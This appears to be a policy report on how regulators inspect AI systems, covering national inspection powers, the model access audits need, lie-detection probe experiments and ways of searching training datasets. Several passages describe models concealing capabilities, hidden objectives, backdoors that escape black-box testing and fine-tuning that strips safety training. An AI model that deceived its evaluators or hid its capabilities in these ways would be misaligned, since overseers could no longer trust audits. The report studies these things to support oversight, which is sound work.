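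In its main work on AI training in 2026, the ICO relied on talks instead. On 8 October it announced that ten developers of foundation models (another term for general-purpose models) had changed their data protection practices or promised to. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. X and its sister company xAI were not on the list because the ICO was already investigating them.

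An earlier guide by a compliance firm, GDPR Local's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, says the ICO was collecting evidence about how the developers complied with the law and seeking assurances that they protected personal data in training, including through controls that stop a model from repeating sensitive information. The guide counts 11 developers, and the eleventh may have been X or xAI. The ICO also published expectations for developers on five topics. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists transparency, the lawful basis for using the data and people's rights over it among them.

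The changes that Privacy Laws & Business describes are to documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain why it processes their data at different stages of developing a model. Apple promised to describe the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters in its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment, which weighs a company's reasons for using personal data against the interests of the people concerned. Better documents help an inspector, who can compare Apple's description of a filter with the filter itself, but they do not show that anyone has done so.

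The ICO can stop AI training through informal engagement. LinkedIn suspended training on its UK members' data in September 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) reports changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and describes companies pausing data processing until they could meet their legal obligations. Published accounts of this work do not mention an assessment notice, a visit or an examination of a dataset, so the ICO probably relied on what the companies told it.

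The ICO also acknowledged that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. This may help explain why it preferred commitments to inspections. If developers cannot fully comply using current methods, inspections would probably find a breach at every one of them, and the ICO would have to decide how to respond.

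### China

China has a rule specifically for inspections of training data. Article 19 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to cooperate when authorities inspect their services. Providers must explain the "source, scale, type, labeling rules, algorithm mechanism" of their training data on request, according to the English text from CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. They must also give the authorities technical support and data.

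The authorities can check these explanations against Article 7. As translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, it requires providers to use data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have people's consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take effective steps to improve the quality, accuracy and diversity of their data. A Chinese official can therefore ask about copyright, privacy and data quality in one inspection, while in the EU different authorities would handle these questions.

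The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They explicitly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover purely internal models, which are the subject of a dispute under the AI Act.

Article 19 does not mention entry to premises, but the police can enter them under separate rules on internet security. The Ministry of Public Security replaced its 2018 rules with Order 176, which took effect on 1 October 2026. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the order more explicitly includes data processing, personal information and algorithms in police inspections.

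Under the new rules, police can patrol online, verify what they find on site, and carry out routine or special inspections, according to the ministry's announcement, carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网) in *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). Only police at city level or above may organise remote tests that probe a system for vulnerabilities or try to break into it. Before visiting companies in a regulated industry, the police must tell the internet regulator and the industry's own regulator, and should try to inspect jointly with them. The ministry encourages online checks because they disrupt businesses less.

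The Ministry of Public Security's consultation draft from late 2025, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, requires at least two officers to take part in a visit and to show their police identification and a notice from a police authority at county level or above. It does not require a judge's approval or advance warning to the company. Under the draft, officers may enter business premises, workplaces and machine rooms, question managers, and read and copy information relevant to the inspection. They may also check whether security measures are working and test the systems for weaknesses.

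For remote break-in tests, by contrast, the draft requires police to tell the company the time and scope beforehand and forbids them to disrupt its systems. Police may scan for vulnerabilities and monitor published content without that warning. These remote methods can reveal a badly protected server, but police would need the company's records or answers to learn much about where the training data on it came from. Like the draft, the final rules have 23 articles and, according to the announcement, reserve break-in tests for city-level police, but the wording on visits may have changed. USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), from an American technology trade group, confirms that the final rules allow online, remote and on-site inspections.

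On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the findings in detail. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 AI services had not put in place the graded system of cybersecurity protection that Chinese law requires. Overall, the bureau complained that most operators had worked on preventing unacceptable outputs but had few verifiable controls over how data moved through their systems.

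One finding was that a leading model developer hired its data labellers through suppliers, which handled the labellers' qualifications and training. The developer neither managed this nor knew anything about it. Such a developer would find it hard to explain its labelling rules under Article 19, because it could not know how the labellers had learned to apply them.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the bureau did not disclose how many companies it had checked, named none of them, and announced no fines or suspensions. The figure also combines three kinds of problem without indicating how serious they were, so it would include both a company with incomplete paperwork for one supplier and one that trained on stolen medical records. The bureau has not described how officers examined the data,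 so they may have opened datasets or only read documents and questioned managers.

The number of failing services is slightly more informative. Faisal reports that by the end of October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's required filing and another 955 applications or functions a separate registration. If the police checked all 2,200, about 9% lacked the required protection, and the share was higher if they checked fewer.

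Order 176 had been in force for only about two months when the bureau reported, so most of the year's inspections probably took place under the 2018 rules. The report indicates that officers will next look at whether companies keep the records the bureau wants, which let an inspector trace each source of data and see how the company used it. According to IT之家, the bureau also warned that a written policy may count as evidence of bad management if the company cannot prove it carried the policy out. This pressures companies to keep logs that an engineer might otherwise delete to save space.

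### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT can open a fact-finding investigation when it suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint. These duties include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of the most heavily trained models, and protecting people from "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring. The ministry can order a company to hand over material, and its officials can enter the company's offices to examine books, documents and other items. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

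The Act covers training data mainly through its rules for high-impact AI, which require companies to be able to give an overview of the data they used, as far as this is technically possible. An investigator could ask for the records behind the overview, though the Act has nothing as specific as China's list.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a large developer. The Act imposes it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach, among other things, but apparently not for refusing to let investigators in. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, during which it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. It will therefore probably make little use of the new power before 2027.

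The clearest Korean example of a regulator examining AI training is older and comes from data protection law. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which can also demand material and enter offices, examined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. It reported in March 2024 that web data used for training could contain Koreans' resident registration numbers and credit card numbers, and that developers did not always remove these before training. It recommended removing them. A pattern search like the one the Apertus team used can find such numbers fairly easily.

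### Written demands in the United States

The United States has no federal law for inspecting AI training pipelines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, relies on civil investigative demands. These are orders, issued before any lawsuit, to produce documents, answer written questions or give testimony. They do not let officials search an office or connect to a company's servers.

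A demand can still cover a training pipeline in detail. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published one that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked which data OpenAI had used to train its models, how it had obtained the data, and whether it had scraped it from the web or bought it from others. It also asked how OpenAI refined its models with human feedback and how it kept personal information out of the training data. In November 2023 the FTC made such demands easier to issue in AI investigations for ten years.

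A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce a demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. Agencies can pass this test easily, but the company, rather than the agency, still searches for the information.

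### When American inspectors need a warrant

If Congress authorized an agency to enter AI companies, the agency would still have to follow the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector wanted to see the private areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the owner refused to let him in without one, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

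The warrant that the Court required is much easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency can show that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as one that inspects a fixed share of businesses in an industry each year, instead of showing that the company has probably broken the law. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. A federal AI inspectorate could probably work under this rule, as long as Congress gave it the power to inspect and it followed a reasonable plan.

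*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. The police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such laws. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also tell owners that inspections will happen and limit when, where and what officials may search, so that it protects owners much as a warrant would.

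AI development would be difficult to fit into this exception. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although they had long been subject to licensing and other rules. The Court has looked at how heavily and for how long the state has regulated an industry, and the first American laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, are about a year old. A government lawyer could still argue that a dangerous model justifies closer supervision than a junkyard does.

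A company can also consent to an inspection, and Congress could make consent a condition of a benefit such as a licence or a government contract. Operators of American nuclear plants, for example, must already accept resident federal inspectors to keep their licences.

### State laws and federal proposals

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, and notify the state's emergency office of serious incidents. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, a point on which the law is clearer than the AI Act. The law does not let officials enter a lab, test a model or open a dataset. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed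 that requirement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation and would have to investigate using general powers to demand records.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. An investigator could use the summary to decide what to ask for, but AB 2013 does not create a power to check it.

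New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar reporting duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office will collect reports and can write rules, but the Act does not set up inspections of labs or their training data.

Late in 2026, proposals for a federal law went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators inside labs, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. To block a training run, the government would need to know about it before it ended, which neither state law provides for. An evaluator working in the building could learn about the run from the people running it.

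A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, reported in October that under the bill evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The government would need good evidence about the model to prove this, so its power would depend heavily on how much access the evaluators had.

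Placing private evaluators in a lab would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A lab could make a similar argument about evaluators whom the law forces it to admit. A law would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it provided for warrants or made access a condition of a licence. Neither Amodei's plan nor the leaked bill was law by early December 2026.

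| Regime | Legal basis | Entry to premises | Remote access | Use on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | GDPR, Article 58(1) | Yes, under national procedure | Not named, but access to data is broad enough | Belgian investigation of a chatbot app; Irish court action over Grok |
| United Kingdom | Data Protection Act 2018, section 146 | Yes, with an assessment notice or warrant | Not named; the ICO can demand copies and help with viewing data | Commitments from ten developers; no known inspection |
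| China | 2023 generative AI measures, Article 19; police Order 176 | Yes, for police | Yes, mainly to test security | 2026 inspections; problems at over 60% of companies |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Yes, but the grace period limits investigations | Not named | None known under the Act; a privacy review of six companies in 2024 |
| United States, federal | FTC civil investigative demands | No; a new inspection law would normally need warrants | No | Questions to OpenAI in 2023 |
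| California and New York | SB 53; RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Reports from developers, without inspections |

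## How much access to the model does an inspection need?

Regulators may usually demand only the access they need, as the AI Act's limits on source code and evaluations show. If an official asks for a model's weights, the company is therefore likely to reply that an ordinary connection to the model and more time would be enough, which is true for some questions.

### What each kind of access can establish

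An authority can measure how a system treats different groups from its outputs alone, but it needs many queries. To check whether a CV filter passes women as often as men, it could submit applications from 5,000 women and 5,000 men and compare the pass rates. Chance would normally distort the difference by no more than two percentage points. With only 50 applications from each group, chance could distort it by about 20 points. Even at three applications a minute, the larger test would take less than three days.

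New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally based on records of real applicants. Cen and Alur note that auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so an employer that never recorded them may have too little data. The auditor can then use made-up applications, but the rules barely explain how to create them, and two auditors could reach different results. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a system with inputs of their choice. Access to the training data can't replace this, because models trained on the same data can behave very differently.

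An inspector who sees only a model's outputs can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could escape millions of queries. Outputs also don't show whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The inspector can get round this by asking for a version of the model without safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts this as black-box access, along with switching off filters and reading the model's written reasoning. For an official who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, getting a version without safeguards may matter more than seeing the model's internals.

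Access to output probabilities lets an inspector measure how likely rare outputs are with fewer queries. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Suppose a data protection authority wants to know how likely a model is to reveal somebody's home address, which affects whether the model counts as anonymous. If the model produces the address once in 10,000 attempts, an inspector who sees only the replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An inspector who can see the probability of each token in the address can multiply them to get the answer from a single query. To allow this, the company has to let the inspector get probabilities for a text of their choice, which its customer interface may not support. The company may also object that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out the model's size and architecture,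 a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

Internal activations, the values a model computes while it handles an input, can give evidence about how it reached an answer. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that tells users what they want to hear. An auditor could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but might miss the topics on which the answers differ. If the activations held no trace of the user's politics, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. An inspector could use this argument with a company that sees no need for internal access in a test of political bias. But a capable model's activations almost certainly contain a trace of any political view the user has just stated, so this test would rarely clear such a model.

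An inspector who can modify the weights can find out whether safeguards would survive tampering. This matters most for models that anyone can download or that customers can fine-tune. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed nearly all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An inspector could use the same method to check a developer's claim that it had removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but would have to use few examples or might teach the model the knowledge being tested for. The inspector can run these tests without a copy of the weights, through what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access.

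Questions about the developer's conduct require documents and interviews. Cen and Alur note that an inspector can learn little about developers' reasoning from a trained model, although the law often depends on intent. They give the example of Facebook, whose ranking formula around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An inspector who had read the formula could have asked about the choice years earlier.

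### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading models had worked only from outputs and a few documents. The paper's main argument was that a model has so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape what they find. A developer that knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

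With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to push the model towards a failure, instead of trying one prompt after another. The auditor can also change the model's internal values directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text.

The paper reviewed other people's research, much of it on image classifiers and open models. It did not compare audits of the same system at different levels of access. One of its examples also gives some support to the view that black-box access is enough. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An inspector with only black-box access can do the same, but won't know which weaknesses those attacks missed.

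Later experiments mostly support the argument, but their results differ on how much deeper access helps. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open models in which altering weights or internal values uncovered harmful abilities that prompts had missed. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. The evidence therefore comes from models that anyone can already inspect, while regulators would mostly need their powers for closed ones.

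*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game, run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. A regulator would worry most about a hidden objective, since the developer may not know of it either. The result doesn't show whether the weights, the data or both made the difference, so a regulator could cite it to support a request for the two together, but not for the weights alone. The paper also cites work by Parrack and others in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

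### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task using whatever the auditor is allowed to see. They varied the access level ℓ, the number of queries n and the number of probe parameters p, and recorded P(ℓ, n, p), the best score they could reach with each combination. If a combination with more access and one with more queries reach the same score, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

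The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the model's answers. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. The small gain from deeper access is expected, because a fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs.

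The second task was to catch a developer that cheats. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They chose substitutes that gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

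A probe that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe could see more than the answers. The average with all the layers was only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes that had just one query per model, and partly because the simulated developer used a fairly sophisticated strategy. In a variant where the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to catch it almost every time.

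This result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The claim holds only if the company passes on the real outputs. Cen is an author of both papers.

### A worked exchange

The third task used four open language models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies. It learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, each a question and a reply, labelled as honest or a lie. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

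| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

An inspector who would be satisfied with a score of about 0.86 can get it from 1,000 transcripts with token probabilities (0.871) or from the text alone of 3,000 transcripts (0.863). If the company refuses to provide probabilities, a regulator might well accept having to collect about 2,000 extra transcripts to avoid a dispute over trade secrets.

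More transcripts didn't make up for the lack of access to a hidden layer. On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored higher (0.924) than 3,000 with only text and probabilities (0.904). Adding the five other layers improved the score very little, as did using a probe 25 times larger.

The averages also hide large differences between the models. For Mistral, 3,000 ordinary transcripts with probabilities scored 0.883 and 180 with one hidden layer scored 0.884, so it took about 17 ordinary transcripts to match one that included the hidden layer. For Gemma, 3,000 ordinary transcripts matched 100 with a hidden layer. For Qwen, 3,000 ordinary transcripts scored 0.884, far below the 0.983 from 100 with a hidden layer. A regulator could not apply one model's ratio to another.

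With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one test, users who said they meant harm asked multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a reply counted as a lie if the model chose a different answer from its usual one. Such lies are close to what a safety regulator would most like to detect, a model that conceals its capabilities. The detectors scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing, but 0.74 for Qwen. They had done better for Llama and Mistral with only text and probabilities, probably because the extra access let them learn details specific to the lies they were trained on.

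Some of the benefit of internal access may also have come from detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself. The researchers computed the hidden layers with that instruction still in the model's input, though they did not give the instruction itself to the probe. This clue would be absent if a model deceived on its own initiative.

Simulated audits differ from real ones in other ways too. The researchers knew which replies were lies, but an inspector usually won't have thousands of labelled examples. The simulated auditor couldn't follow up a suspicious answer with a better question, as a person would. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models in the third are much weaker than the ones the AI Office is most concerned about. The experiments did not cover fine-tuning, training data or documents. They are good evidence that the value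 of access depends on the task, but their exact figures are only illustrations.

### Levels of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data. Level 2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed description of the developer's internal tests. Level 3 adds activations, full control over fine-tuning, and details of what the training data contains and how the developer selected it. They recommend level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for large jumps in capability, and level 3 where, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the result.

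The levels of access also include time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with so little time can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deeper access is of limited use to them.

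Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that would be very hard to find from outputs, even with the full dataset. But they also say that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because probabilities give a precise result from fewer samples. The two papers are compatible if whether one kind of access can replace another depends on what the inspector lacks. More queries reduce the effect of chance, but they can't supply information that the outputs don't contain.

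Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, start from how confident the auditor needs to be, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and probabilities from several versions; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
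| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, part of the training data, staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models' internals, training data, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

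The two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain, and many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain from a larger market. The levels are still useful to a regulator because they show what kinds of error an inspection could miss with a given amount of access. An authority that suspects fraud could use them to explain why a few weeks of testing outputs would not settle the matter.

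The two scales don't match. Output probabilities are in the lowest level of Brundage and colleagues' scale but in the middle level of Charnock and colleagues'. A regulator would therefore do better to list the exact items it wants than to demand "level 2 access".

The outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit either scale well. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published their findings. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. They also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again.

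### When more queries would do

A regulator can often work out how much access it needs before it asks for any, by defining the question, deciding how precise the answer must be, and calculating how many queries that would take. If 10,000 queries would measure a pass rate or an error rate well enough, the regulator will struggle to show that it needs the weights. If it is looking for something that happens once in a million replies, it would need about three million queries, or nearly two years at three a minute. It could then ask for output probabilities or a faster connection, or let the company choose between the two. If the company limits the number of queries, it weakens its own argument that queries are enough.

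Internal access is easier to justify when the model's outputs can't settle the question. If the company runs the queries and passes on the results, an authority may be unable to tell whether the answers have been altered. It should first compare them with answers from an ordinary customer account. If that is impossible, or the answers differ, it has a specific reason to ask for activations. Outputs also can't settle a claim that dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model, because a refusal looks the same whether the knowledge is gone or still there. Fine-tuning the model can help show which is true.

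The authority should also have a method that works for its question. The lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies, so a company could fairly object to handing over activations for a detector that nobody has tested on the relevant kind of deception. The authority will also have a stronger case if it asks only for the layers its method uses. One hidden layer near the output provided most of the benefit for detecting lies, while the layer nearest the input also helped to expose swapped answers.

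## How is a training dataset checked?

An inspector who gets access to a training dataset has to find a few files among billions, which are too many to read. The inspector also has to confirm that the developer trained the model on this dataset, since a company that expects trouble could remove pirated books before handing over the files. Search methods take little compute and work on very large datasets. Methods that tie a dataset to a model are newer, and researchers have so far demonstrated them only on fairly small models or on single training steps.

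### Random samples

Olmo 3's pre-training data contained up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 30,000 years to read without a break. The simplest alternative to reading it all is to read a random sample. If a fraction p of the documents contains what the inspector is looking for, the chance that none of n random documents contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such document, n has to be about 3/p. If one document in a thousand contains a bank account number, the inspector needs to read about 3,000 documents.

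An inspector who reads 3,000 random documents and finds no account numbers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one document in a thousand contains one. In a dataset of ten billion documents, up to about ten million could still contain one. If 30 of the 3,000 documents contain account numbers, the true share is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%, which is precise enough to test a developer's claim about its filter.

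The inspector has to choose which documents to check, for example by generating random numbers and asking for the documents at those positions in the dataset. The sample should come from the mixture the developer trained on, not from the larger pool of data.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare material. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of some 5.8 billion images (Fortune, 2023) that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers found 3,226 suspected abuse images, according to 404 Media, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one suspected image in 1.8 million, so an inspector would need about 5.4 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding one. Viewing that many at one image a second, eight hours a day, would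 take 187 days. In most countries it would also be illegal for an ordinary researcher to search for such images by eye.

The researchers instead matched files against lists of known abuse images. David Thiel, who led the work, explained the method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION-5B contains links, captions and some data about each image, but not the images themselves, so Thiel's team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image, computes a fingerprint of how it looks, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The service allowed about five queries a second. At that rate, checking 5.4 million randomly chosen links would take 12 days and find about three matches, and checking the whole dataset would take about 37 years.

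The team therefore started with the images most likely to be illegal, using captions and the dataset's own scores for sexual content. It sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which removed false alarms. LAION-5B came with a numerical summary of what each image depicts, so the team could look up the images most similar to each confirmed one. This gave the team hundreds of thousands of new images to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that were not yet on any list.

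Finally, the team compared exact fingerprints, or cryptographic hashes, in the dataset with a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Computers can compare billions of hashes quickly, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. PhotoDNA's fingerprints tolerate small changes, so they are better at finding altered copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view any abuse content.

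The 3,226 images are a minimum, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and the images behind them may still have been online when developers trained on the dataset. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times higher. If so, one to three million random draws would probably have included at least one of these images, but that is still far too many to check by eye.

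LAION withdrew the dataset. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that LAION later republished it with thousands of links removed. Thiel had warned that people could use a public record of the deletions to find the images. A regulator that orders a similar clean-up would have to keep its findings secret for the same reason.

### Searching text and source logs

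Whole-file matching works less well for text, because developers strip menus, change formatting and cut long documents into pieces. A full-text index is more useful. One common kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A computer can then find a phrase by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain it. For 5.9 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps. The index would fill roughly 35 terabytes, which is little storage for a company that trains large models.

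To check whether a dataset contains a novel, an inspector could search it for 20 distinctive sentences from different chapters. One match might come from a review that quotes the book, but if all 20 appear in order in one document, the dataset almost certainly contains the book. The search would miss a translation or a paraphrase, and it can miss sentences that contain scanning errors. An inspector who relies on the developer's index should also test it by taking some random documents from the dataset and checking that the index finds phrases from them.

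To check whether a developer had permission to use its data, the inspector needs a log of sources and licences, since the text of an article rarely shows whether its publisher had refused AI crawlers. The inspector can compare the web domains in the log with the saved robots.txt files without reading any articles. To test the log, the inspector can trace 300 random documents back to their sources. If all 300 entries are right, no more than about 1% of the log is likely to be wrong. Tracing is harder when the developer used someone else's dataset and recorded only its name. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes keeping the source, licence and processing steps in the same entry as each document, so that they stay together when the data moves.

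### Tracing an output back to the data

Sometimes an inspector starts with something a model has written, such as a false accusation against a real person, and wants to know which training documents led to it. Methods for this are called training data attribution. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that these methods estimate how the model's behaviour would differ if the developer had left a document out of the training data.

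The most direct way to measure a document's influence on a model's output is to train the model again without the document, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. One project trained more than 100,000 small networks on different parts of a dataset to measure such effects. Searching for documents that produce internal activations similar to the output's takes less computation, but a similar document did not necessarily influence the output.

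Cheng and colleagues consider influence functions the most practical option. They use gradients, which give the direction in which a piece of text would push the model's weights during training. The score for document i is

g_queryᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

where g_query is the gradient for the output, g_i is the gradient for the document, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A large score means that training on the document probably had a large effect on how likely the output was.

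Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as pre-training the model. Storing a compressed gradient of 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion text sequences takes about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. When Cheng and colleagues wrote in mid-2024, nobody had tested this on the most advanced models, and they did not know how much the compression would reduce accuracy. Attribution could help an inspector decide which documents to read first, but a high score would be weak evidence that a document caused an output. Attribution also cannot find a document that the developer has left out of the dataset it shows to the inspector.

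### Testing the finished model for traces

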